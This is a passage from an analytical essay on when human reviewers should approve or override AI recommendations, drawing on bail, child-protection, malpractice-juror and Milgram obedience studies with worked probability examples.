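It also matters when researchers ask about responsibility. Faas and colleagues asked after a crash, and Nyilasy and colleagues asked after the bank had discovered a mistake. An assessor deciding whether to sign a refusal doesn't yet know how it will turn out. A fall is only one of several things that might happen to the patient, and the assessor may be thinking mostly about the next file.

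Once the patient has fallen, the assessor knows the refusal was harmful and may feel they should have foreseen it. That could make them feel more responsible than they did when they signed. They may also want to defend themselves to an employer or a court, and to their own conscience, which would tend to lower the responsibility they report.

Responsibility can influence a decision only if the reviewer feels or anticipates it beforehand. A reviewer might feel little responsibility while approving an AI's output and a great deal after it causes harm. A survey taken afterwards would then show no drop in responsibility, even if a drop had made the approval easier. Hüholt and Szech asked people about responsibility before there was any outcome, and delegating to an AI was associated with a larger drop in felt responsibility than delegating to a person. Their result and the lending experiments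 could both be accurate if using an AI reduces people's sense of responsibility more when they make a decision than after it goes wrong.

Many reviewers never learn that a decision led to harm. A claims assessor may never hear what happened to a patient who went home too early, especially if the family doesn't appeal. Any responsibility the assessor would have felt on learning that the patient fell then has no effect on the next refusal, unless they imagine it before they sign.

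## When does a reviewer have good reason to approve despite doubt?

It can be sensible to sign a decision one doubts. Suppose software recommends refusing an insurance claim and the assessor doubts the recommendation. The assessor still has a reason to sign if they know that the software has a better record than they do on similar cases, or that a manager will want an explanation if an override turns out badly. But an assessor who defers to the software's record has come to think the refusal is probably right, even without seeing why, so only an assessor who signs to avoid trouble is approving against their own judgment.

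### Who is right when they disagree?

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a reviewer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to err whether the reviewer is right or wrong. Out of 100 cases, the AI is right and the reviewer wrong in 27 (100 × 0.9 × 0.3), and the reviewer is right and the AI wrong in 7 (100 × 0.1 × 0.7). They disagree in 34 cases, and the AI is right in 27 of those, or 79%. A reviewer with no special knowledge of the case should therefore usually defer to the AI.

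But the 70% is an average over easy and hard cases. The assessor may have just learned from a patient's daughter that the patient lives alone, up three flights of stairs. If the reviewer is justifiably 95% sure of this case, the chance that the AI is right and the reviewer wrong is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The probability that the AI is right, given that they disagree, falls to

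0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 32%,

and the reviewer should override.

The AI is right 90% of the time, so if its errors are independent of the reviewer's, the reviewer has to be more than 90% sure before their own answer is more likely to be correct. When a reviewer who is 80% sure disagrees with the AI, the AI is still right 69% of the time. The reviewer's confidence also has to be justified. If people who feel 95% sure in such cases are right only 80% of the time, the 69% figure applies to them too.

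Real errors are probably not independent, since a confusing file can mislead both the software and the assessor. This usually strengthens the case for deferring. If both are wrong in 8 cases out of 100, rather than the 3 that independence implies, they disagree in 24 cases and the AI is right in 22 of them (92%). Even if they were never wrong on the same case, the AI would be right in 30 of 40 disagreements (75%). So with these averages, a reviewer can't justify an override by general competence alone. They need to know something about the particular case, or about a weakness of the AI on cases of that type.

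### Do real overrides improve decisions?

Much of the best evidence comes from bail hearings, where US judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime.

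A judge can depart from the algorithm because they prefer to release more people, or because they disagree about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared those defendants' misconduct with the misconduct that would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The researchers could therefore use the results of lenient judges, who released nearly everyone in a risk group, to estimate how the whole group would have behaved.

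In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

These successful judges had about as much experience as the rest, and overrode the algorithm about as often and for seemingly similar defendants. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Experienced judges therefore can't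 assume their doubts are good ones.

The estimates depend on extrapolating from lenient judges. Without that step, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm, although several ways of extrapolating gave similar answers. The review *Man and machine* (2026) also points out that the sample was small, at 62 judges. The study covers only the doubts that judges acted on. If judges tend to override when they feel surest, the unmeasured doubts they kept to themselves may have been weaker.

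A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a more favourable picture of human judgment. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions noticeably more accurate. But following the algorithm in every case would have made them worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for many people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

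The two results conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to each judge's release rate, so they compared only how well judge and algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the recommendations as they stood, including how harsh they were. A judge can be worse than an algorithm at telling defendants apart and still be right to reject many of its recommendations because it sets the bar for release too high. The answer also depends on how bad each mistake is. When the danger was a new violent crime, the judge's decisions were preferable as long as an unnecessary cash bail counted for at least 0.35 times as much as wrongly releasing someone. When the danger was a missed court date, the figure was 1.63. The results were interim, and an earlier analysis of the same trial evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025)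 note in *Better Together?*

Grimon and Mills ran a larger trial in child protection. For a random selection of 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect, teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score similar to Allegheny County's. The children in those cases had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than those in the control group. The workers did not achieve this by investigating more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, they were freer to discuss what had changed and who had custody.

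Grimon and Mills tested whether the workers should simply have followed the score by estimating what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They favoured the algorithm by assuming that children whom only the workers chose to investigate would have been just as well off without a visit. Even so, the workers who had the score did at least as well as the algorithm alone, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. These workers knew what the score was based on and had details of the current allegation that it left out.

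Research in other fields is less encouraging. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, at least when the AI is more accurate than the people. It suggests that one reason is that reviewers want to feel useful. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

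So a reviewer whose doubt is only a general impression should often go along with an accurate AI, but often shouldn't if they know a relevant fact that the AI lacks. Always deferring would lose what the best bail judges and the child-protection teams contribute. Telling everyone to trust their instincts would probably do more harm in the mid-Atlantic city, where most of the judges' overrides made things worse.

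### When overriding costs the reviewer

An assessor can be confident that the software is wrong and still have a reason to approve, if the consequences of being wrong are worse for someone who overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this situation mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as detaining a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing them. The organisation loses *c*₁ if the decision-maker is needlessly cautious and *c*₂ if a risk ends in harm. The decision-maker feels these losses too, plus an extra loss, Δ₁ or Δ₂, for a mistake that went against the recommendation.

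| Outcome | Cost to the organisation | Cost to the decision-maker after a "safe" recommendation | Cost to the decision-maker after a "risky" recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless caution | *c*₁ | *c*₁ | *c*₁ + Δ₁ |
| Harmful risk | *c*₂ | *c*₂ + Δ₂ | *c*₂ |
| Correct decision | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a reviewer with recommendation-dependent preferences, a mistake hurts more if it went against a recommendation. This could be because an employer audits or criticises people after a failed override. It could also be because of the reviewer's own regret, since people tend to feel losses more keenly than gains and may use the recommendation as the baseline for measuring a loss.

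If *p* is the probability of harm, taking the risk has an expected cost of *p* × *c*₂, and playing safe has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*₁. Without any extra costs, the risk is worth taking when

*p* ≤ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

After a "safe" recommendation, the threshold falls to

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₂),

and after a "risky" one it rises to

(*c*₁ + Δ₁) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₁).

Suppose needless caution carries a loss of 1, a harmful risk carries a loss of 3, and taking a harmful risk against a recommendation of caution adds a loss of 2. With the added loss, the risk is worth taking only if the probability of harm is below 1/6, rather than 1/4. Now take a judge who has given a recommendation to detain due weight as evidence and still puts the danger at 20%. On the organisation's losses, release is better, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for detention. The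 added loss raises the figure for release to 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, so the judge rationally follows the recommendation and detains someone they think should go free.

A recommendation also provides information, and an example in the paper makes it possible to separate its two effects. The judge and the algorithm each have a private clue about the defendant, a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The defendant will cause harm if the two numbers add up to at least 1, and the algorithm recommends detention when its own number is above a half. Applying the costs above to 24 defendants whom the algorithm would detain, with the judge's clues spread evenly, gives the following:

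- Without a recommendation, the judge would release 6 of them.
- After learning of the recommendation, the judge still thinks that 3 of the 6 should go free.
- Because of the extra cost, the judge releases only 2.

The judge switches in 4 of 6 initial disagreements, but 3 of those switches are sincere. The judge still wants to release the other 3 defendants but detains 1 of them, so the rate of approval against judgment is one-third.

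The claims assessor faces the opposite danger, because the software recommends the risky action of sending the patient home. Suppose unnecessary care carries a penalty of 1, a fall carries a penalty of 3, and giving unnecessary care against the recommendation adds a further penalty of 2. The chance of a fall below which the assessor sends the patient home rises from 1/4 to 1/2. An assessor who puts that chance at 40% would normally keep the patient in care, but now signs the refusal.

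In this model, a reviewer faces no extra penalty for an override that turns out to be right. A reviewer who is certain the AI is wrong can therefore override safely, however severe the penalty for mistakes. Melissa Beebe, the oncology nurse, described roughly this arrangement when she said she would face discipline if she overrode a sepsis alert and was wrong. NaviHealth's length-of-stay target was different, because every extra day counted towards it whether or not the patient needed the care.

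A penalty on every override is much harder to resist. If the penalty is 2, signing has the lower expected loss until the chance of a fall reaches 3/4. If it is 3, an assessor who looks only at these losses signs even when a fall is certain. Firms that judge staff by how often they agree with the software could therefore suppress the overrides that are most likely to be right.

The reviewer's reason for approving is a bad one for the organisation, even if the organisation created it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when people have more to lose by going against recommendations, they follow them more but their decisions never improve, because they stop acting on what they know. In some cases the organisation would do better to give no recommendation.

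### Recommendations as cover for judges

Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a change in Kentucky's bail rules to test whether recommendations do more than inform. Before June 2011, the state's judges could see whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. After that, they also received a recommendation not to demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. The recommendation followed directly from the rating, so it gave judges no new information about the defendant. If judges used algorithms only as evidence, the recommendation should have had no effect.

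*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases. The policy also required judges to consider the risk rating, which may explain part of the increase. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the rating in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, where judges could have learned almost nothing from the rating.

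Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less serious for judges, because they could share the blame with whoever designed the policy if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. In the example above, lowering the weight on a harmful release from 3 to 2 would raise the threshold for release from 1/4 to 1/3. But Albright did not measure fear of blame, and judges may also have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted them to do, in which case following it would be closer to obedience.

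The results also don't show that judges were acting against their own judgment. Some may have long thought that these defendants should be released without paying, and required money only to protect themselves. The recommendation would have made it easier for these judges to do what they already believed was right, so agreeing more often with an algorithm can be a sign of more independence.

Elections provide another test, because they change how much a mistake could hurt a judge without changing the evidence about a defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. Persuasion is a poor explanation, because judges are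 unlikely to find the algorithm more convincing only in the weeks before an election. But they may have become harsher towards defendants who looked dangerous, and might have done so without any recommendation.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement with an AI

Doctors might reasonably fear that a patient's lawyer will point to an AI's warning and ask why they ignored it. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this with 1,334 adults who acted as jurors in one of two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other a radiologist had missed a cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, whether it had found the problem, and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentage of participants who sided against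 the radiologist:

| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher when the AI had flagged the bleed than when there was no AI. The radiologist had made the same mistake in both versions, so this is good evidence for the extra penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess assume. Agreement with the AI did not reliably protect the radiologist unless jurors knew that the AI rarely missed anything. A radiologist who misses a bleed therefore seems to be hurt more by an AI that disagreed than helped by one that agreed.

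An AI's alarm also suggests that the bleed was visible, and so that a careful radiologist would have seen it, so jurors may not have objected to disagreement with the AI as such. Learning that half of the AI's alarms were false weakened that inference, and the share siding against the radiologist fell to 48.8%, close to the level without AI. The same information made much less difference in the cancer case. Bernstein told Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, that people may come to think of AI as magic that never makes mistakes.

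*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, examined whether it matters if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed, that the radiologist had disagreed, and that the patient had suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

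A first reading without the AI may therefore protect a doctor who later disagrees with the AI. It is also the first of the records researchers need to separate persuasion from deference. However, the radiologist in the experiment who gave an opinion before seeing the AI's result also read the scan twice, so the experiment can't show whether jurors valued the independent opinion or just the extra effort.

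In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird concludes that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with an AI, because a disagreement that turns out to be wrong "will be used against you". Patients then undergo unnecessary scans and the worry that comes with them. The model predicts the same excess of caution after a "safe" recommendation.

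These experiments all concern missed findings. None tests how people judge a doctor who doubts an AI's wrong advice but follows it, harming the patient. In the closest version, the AI and the radiologist both missed the problem, but nothing suggests that the radiologist had suspected a bleed and deferred to the AI. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a doubtful output needs to know how people judge harmful approvals as well as harmful overrides.

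Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) made that comparison in experiments reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They asked US adults about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient, so the AI's advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and right when the doctor rejected it. The 1,356 participants in the analysis rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

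They were more forgiving of doctors who followed the AI. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the average rating was 5.77 for accepting the advice and 3.87 for rejecting it. When it recommended the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.09 and 4.55. A doctor worried about a lawsuit would therefore have good reason to accept standard advice and no clear reason to reject unusual advice.

More recent results point the same way but less strongly. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. Among 1,202 US adults, the gap for standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71, and accepting or rejecting unusual advice made almost no difference. They also asked 248 German doctors, since German courts rely heavily on medical experts where US courts use juries. The doctors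 rated accepting standard advice 6.03 and rejecting it 5.31, so the preference for following the AI isn't confined to laypeople.

Participants in these experiments read what the doctor did, but the researchers did not vary what the doctor privately believed. An email in which the doctor called the dose a mistake the day before giving it might change jurors' minds considerably. Following an AI may therefore give the least protection to reviewers who doubted it and left a record of their doubt. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury.

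The size of the penalty matters too. A doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit depends on how likely the patient is to come to harm as well as on how a jury would react, as Tobia and colleagues point out. Suppose that jurors would side against a doctor in 73% of cases after a harmful override and 50% after a harmful approval, as they did in the brain-bleed experiment when the AI had and had not flagged the problem. Suppose also that either mistake would hurt the patient equally. A doctor who thinks the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and who cares only about avoiding blame, should follow it as long as

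0.50 × *p* < 0.73 × (1 − *p*),

which means until they are about 59% sure that it is wrong. Without the difference in blame, the figure would be 50%. So a penalty of this size could tip close decisions, but it would not give a doctor who is 90% sure a reason to go along. Approval by someone that confident needs another explanation, such as a rule, a target or an unpleasant conversation with a manager.

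### Blame for approving

Approving can also be risky for the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

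Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored repeated trouble with a clogged filter and the control room's design had misled the operators. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and attention turned to the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

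People blamed the operators at Three Mile Island for overriding an automatic safety system and Uber's driver for failing to override one. A reviewer therefore can't count on avoiding blame by always agreeing with the machine. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this idea to a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends a medicine dangerous to the patient and the nurse doesn't notice, the blame falls on the nurse. The lending experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues support this prediction, since participants gave a person a larger share of the responsibility when their partner was an AI.

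Elish worked from a few famous accidents and their news coverage, so the argument shows how such blame can arise but not how often it does. The argument also concerns people who had limited control or poor information, but it may be fair to blame an assessor who has read the file, knows that the refusal is wrong and could have rejected it, even if the manager who set the target deserves more of the blame.

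Reviewers can also worry that relying on an AI makes them look lazy. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people classify blurred images with help from an AI that was right 85% of the time. All of them knew they would have a short video call with a researcher at the end, and half expected the researcher to tell them how their use of the AI compared with other people's. That half switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often and were 2.7 points less accurate, although their pay depended only on accuracy. So some workplaces may push reviewers to override an AI they believe.

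Whether fear of blame favours approval depends on how the penalty for wrongly overriding the recommendation compares with the penalty for wrongly approving it. In the claims example, an extra penalty of 2 for unnecessary care given against the recommendation raised the threshold for sending a patient home from 1/4 to 1/2. To bring it back to 1/4, the assessor would need to expect an extra penalty of 6, on top of the original 3, for a fall after a refusal they had signed. That is possible if a fall leads to a lawsuit or a newspaper story. But most falls don't, and the assessor may never hear about them, while the manager sees the length-of-stay figures either way.

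## Does closeness to the people affected change what reviewers approve?

A claims assessor is usually far from the patient a wrong refusal would hurt and much closer to the manager who wants the refusal signed. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people obeyed less when they were nearer to the learner they were told to shock, and less when the experimenter was further away. There is little comparable research on people who review AI outputs, and the most similar studies, which are mostly about photographs, give mixed results.

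### Moving the learner closer

During pilot studies, Milgram began to suspect that distance from the learner affected obedience. Participants could dimly see the learner through silvered glass, and they often turned their heads away while giving the shocks. One explained, "I didn't want to see the consequences of what I had done." They kept giving the shocks anyway, and Milgram wondered whether people would disobey if the learner were harder to ignore.

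He then ran four versions of the experiment with 40 men in each. The first was the baseline, in which the learner sat in the next room and pounded on the wall. In the second, participants could also hear him protest and cry out. In the third, he sat a few feet away in the same room. In the fourth, he received a shock only when his hand was on a metal plate. At 150 volts he refused to put it there, and the experimenter ordered the participant to force it down. Haslam and colleagues checked the results against Milgram's handwritten data sheets:

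| Where the learner was | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Next room, with his voice audible | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Same room, with the participant holding his hand down | 12 of 40 (30%) |

The overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance. The odds of going to the end fell more than fourfold, from 26:14 in the first version to 12:28 in the last. The effect of each separate step is less certain. Hearing the learner's voice made almost no difference, the largest fall came when he moved into the room, and the difference of four people between the last two versions could easily be due to chance.

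Each move changed more than distance. When the participant and the learner shared a room, they could see each other. Holding the learner's hand down took physical force. Closeness may also have changed what people believed, since a man screaming a few feet away might be more convincing than one behind a wall. Without a record of participants' private judgments, the series can't show how much closeness helped people act on existing doubts rather than giving them new ones.

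The assessor is further from the patient than any of these participants were from the learner. Even participants who heard only the pounding knew at that moment that something was wrong, whereas a patient may fall weeks after the refusal.

### Moving the experimenter away

In another version, the experimenter gave the first instructions in person, then left the laboratory and gave the rest by telephone. Only 9 of 40 participants (22.5%) went to 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 when he sat a few feet away. Some of those who continued gave weaker shocks than the procedure required, and several falsely assured the experimenter that they were raising the level as instructed. Milgram thought they found this easier than openly refusing. In other sessions, the experimenter came back after someone had refused him by telephone, and he could often get the person to go further.

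All of this fits the idea that people obey largely to avoid a confrontation. But participants in the telephone version may also have heard fewer direct orders. According to Haslam and colleagues, who used Milgram's archive, the experimenter was called away, told the participant to continue alone, and left a telephone number. Explicit direction had the largest effect in their analysis. When the experimenter left recorded instructions instead, 15 of 40 participants (37.5%) went to the end, but the difference from the 9 in the telephone version could be chance. In their regression, the experimenter's absence reduced the odds of full obedience by about two-thirds. However, they coded both versions as giving explicit directions, so the regression can't separate the effect of the experimenter's absence from the effect of fewer orders.

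An assessor whose manager works in another building is in a similar position to the participants on the telephone. But claims software usually records every decision, so the assessor can't secretly keep a patient in care while reporting that the refusal went through. Distance from the manager may help less when the assessor can only disobey openly.

### Varying both distances at once

Milgram ran his versions at different times, and never put the participant in a room with the learner while the experimenter sat elsewhere. Dolinski and Grzyb filled both gaps in 2024 by randomly assigning 160 people to four arrangements, with 20 women and 20 men in each. The experimenter was either in the participant's room or not, and so was the learner. They used the same ten-switch procedure as the robot experiment. SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* gives the number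 who pressed all ten:

| Person | In the participant's room | Elsewhere | Effect of presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 69 of 80 (86%) | 59 of 80 (74%) | 12.5 points more obedience |
| Learner | 57 of 80 (71%) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 16 points less obedience |

(The first row adds up to 128 obedient people and the second to 127, although both describe the same 160 participants. At least one figure must be slightly wrong, but an error of one person hardly matters.)

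These effects are moderate, and the experiment was too small to measure them precisely. The true effect of the experimenter's presence could be from almost zero to about 25 percentage points, and the learner's from about 4 to 29. These ranges overlap too much to conclude that the learner's presence matters more than the experimenter's. The short procedure also left little room for larger effects, since participants pressed an average of more than 9.8 of the ten switches when the experimenter was in the room and the learner was behind a wall.

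Dolinski said that people were especially likely to spare the learner when he was in the room and the experimenter wasn't. The conflict explanation predicts this, since both changes make refusing easier. However, SWPS University combines the results for pairs of arrangements, so we can't tell from those totals whether the two changes together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The claims assessor's situation most resembles the arrangement in which all three people were in different rooms.

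### Why might being close matter?

Milgram suggested several reasons why people disobeyed more when the learner was near. Seeing someone in pain may arouse sympathy and makes the pain harder to put out of mind. When the switch and the scream are in the same room, the participant may feel more strongly that one causes the other. The learner can also see the participant, which may make the participant ashamed. Finally, when the learner is behind a wall, the participant and the experimenter are alone together, whereas a learner in the room is a possible ally.

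Milgram's results give only limited support to the idea that people mainly needed to know more about the consequences. Almost as many people continued to the highest shock when they heard the victim cry out through the wall as when they heard only pounding, although the cries conveyed much more. But each version had only 40 participants, so the experiment could have missed a real drop of 20 percentage points.

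The evidence is better for sympathy, or at least for some kind of bond. In one version, the learner was a friend or relative of the participant. He sat in another room as usual, but only 3 of 20 participants (15%) went to 450 volts. Some may have stopped because they feared his reproach afterwards rather than out of sympathy. In Poland, Dolinski and a colleague ran 15 variations of the experiment with about 700 people over nearly a decade. According to *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, a Holistic News interview with one of the researchers, the most effective way to reduce obedience was to create a sense of unity between teacher and learner, which they did by having both fill out a questionnaire of eight statements.

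Whether people feel they are causing the harm probably matters too. In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, the participant only read out the word pairs while another person pressed the shock switches, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. Reviewers may feel similarly removed from the harm when software makes the recommendation and another department stops the payments.

None of the versions of Milgram's experiment separates seeing the learner from being seen by him. This matters for reviewers because a photograph lets them see the patient without being seen. If people avoid harming someone nearby mainly because they fear that person's reproach, putting a patient's picture in the file should have very little effect on what reviewers approve, but telling the patient who made the decision might have more.

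### High stakes with nobody in sight

Liel and Zalmanson found that crowd-workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had more real-life impact. This finding concerns impact rather than closeness, so it differs from Milgram's distance effect, though it may look like a modern form of it. An engineer who approves software for a car's brakes may know that a mistake could kill people and never picture any of them. A clerk who deals with a parking fine may be face to face with the driver, although very little is at stake.

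Closeness adds a third term to the earlier formula for the strain of approving a doubtful output, in which *p* was the chance that the AI is wrong and *h* the harm of a wrong approval:

strain = *w* × *p* × *h*.

Here *w* is how heavily the harm weighs on this reviewer at the moment of deciding. Raising the stakes increases *h*, while bringing the patient closer to the reviewer should increase *w* even if the injury would be just as bad. Closeness can also change *p*, because a patient who sounds confused on the telephone gives the assessor evidence about whether they can manage at home.

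Milgram's experiments include a rough test of *h* alone. In one version, the learner mentioned a slight heart condition before the shocks began and later shouted that his heart was bothering him. This should have made the shocks seem far more dangerous, but 26 of 40 people continued to the maximum shock, compared with 25 of 40 when he protested without mentioning his heart. Moving the learner into the room, by contrast, did reduce obedience. The heart-condition comparison is imperfect because the experimenter assured participants that the shocks would cause no permanent damage, and Milgram had also moved to a plainer laboratory.

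Liel and Zalmanson's result on stakes seems to conflict with Milgram's, but their workers could get the right answer by looking more carefully, whereas Milgram's participants already knew that the learner wanted to stop. The result also provides little evidence about whether workers would conform less if they could see someone their labels affected.

### Names and faces in the file

Few experiments, if any, seem to vary whether people reviewing an AI's recommendations see a name, a photograph or the affected person directly. The closest evidence comes from people who made similar judgments without AI advice.

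Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, asked 1,600 crowd-workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each worker read 50 short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The profiles included a photograph, the defendant's race, both or neither. Workers predicted reoffending for 54.7% of defendants when they saw neither and 54.8% when they saw only a photograph. With both, the figure fell to 53.1%, and the drop appeared only among women.

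The photograph alone therefore made no visible difference, at least to the workers' predictions. The workers knew their answers wouldn't send anyone to jail, and they could earn a $5 bonus for accuracy, so they had little reason to let sympathy influence them. In the formula, the photograph left *p* almost unchanged, and the experiment didn't test *w*.

Radiologists usually make decisions without meeting the patient. *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination* (Turner and Hadas-Halpern, 2008) reported on 267 patients who agreed to be photographed before a CT scan. The photograph appeared automatically when a radiologist opened the file. Three months later, the same radiologists saw 30 of the scans again without the photographs. All 30 had incidental findings, meaning abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan. In 80% of cases, the radiologists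 did not report these findings the second time.

The selection of scans may explain part of this large drop. If radiologists had reported something in all 30 the first time, the second reading could only match the first or do worse. Comparison groups described by Diagnostic Imaging reduce this concern. Reports were also fuller when the photograph appeared only at the second reading, and scans that radiologists read twice without a photograph showed no consistent change.

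The photographs showed radiologists more than the patient's face. Turner and Hadas-Halpern note that some showed suffering or physical signs of disease. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* describes cases at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta where a photograph helped confirm who the patient was, which side of the body the image showed, or how the patient was positioned. A radiologist might use this information to write a better report without feeling any closer to the patient.

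All 15 radiologists in the 2008 study said they felt more empathy after seeing the photographs, and those involved said they read the scans more meticulously without taking longer. If so, photographs might help a reviewer who would otherwise skim the file, but they may not help one who has read it, disagrees with the software and is about to sign anyway.

Radiology Business' *Does placing a patient’s photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?* describes a much larger study, which analyzed nearly 61,000 radiology reports from 2021 and 2022, about 18% of them for patients with a photograph on file. Radiologists were less likely to recommend further imaging for those patients, whereas in the 2008 study they made more recommendations when they saw a photograph. The photographs in the larger study weren't randomly assigned, and patients who have one may differ in other ways, such as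 by visiting the hospital more often. Jeffrey Guenette and his colleagues suggested that a photograph may make the encounter more personal, but they couldn't say whether the patients received better or worse care.

### The people outside the file

Closeness can also make decisions worse. People tend to do more for a particular, recognisable person than for people known only as a number, which psychologists call the "identifiable-victim effect". A reviewer who sees one patient's face may give that patient too much weight and forget the other people the decision affects.

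Showing radiologists a patient's photo may not help even that patient. Diagnostic Imaging's *Will patient pics improve or harm interpretation quality* argues that small incidental findings often turn out to be harmless, and that proving this can require more scans, more radiation and sometimes a needle biopsy, and cause a good deal of worry. Radiologists who find more because they care more may therefore harm some patients.

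The problem is clearest when helping the visible person puts someone else at risk. In the earlier bail example, needlessly detaining a defendant had a weight of 1 and a harmful release had a weight of 3, so release was worth it if the chance of harm was below 1/4. Suppose that meeting the defendant doubles the weight the judge gives to needless detention. The threshold rises to

2 / (2 + 3) = 2/5,

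and the judge now releases people with a 35% chance of harming somebody. If the judge instead meets the victim of a similar crime, and this doubles the weight on a harmful release, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 6) = 1/7. The evidence about the defendant is the same in both cases, and the judge has become no better at telling dangerous defendants from safe ones.

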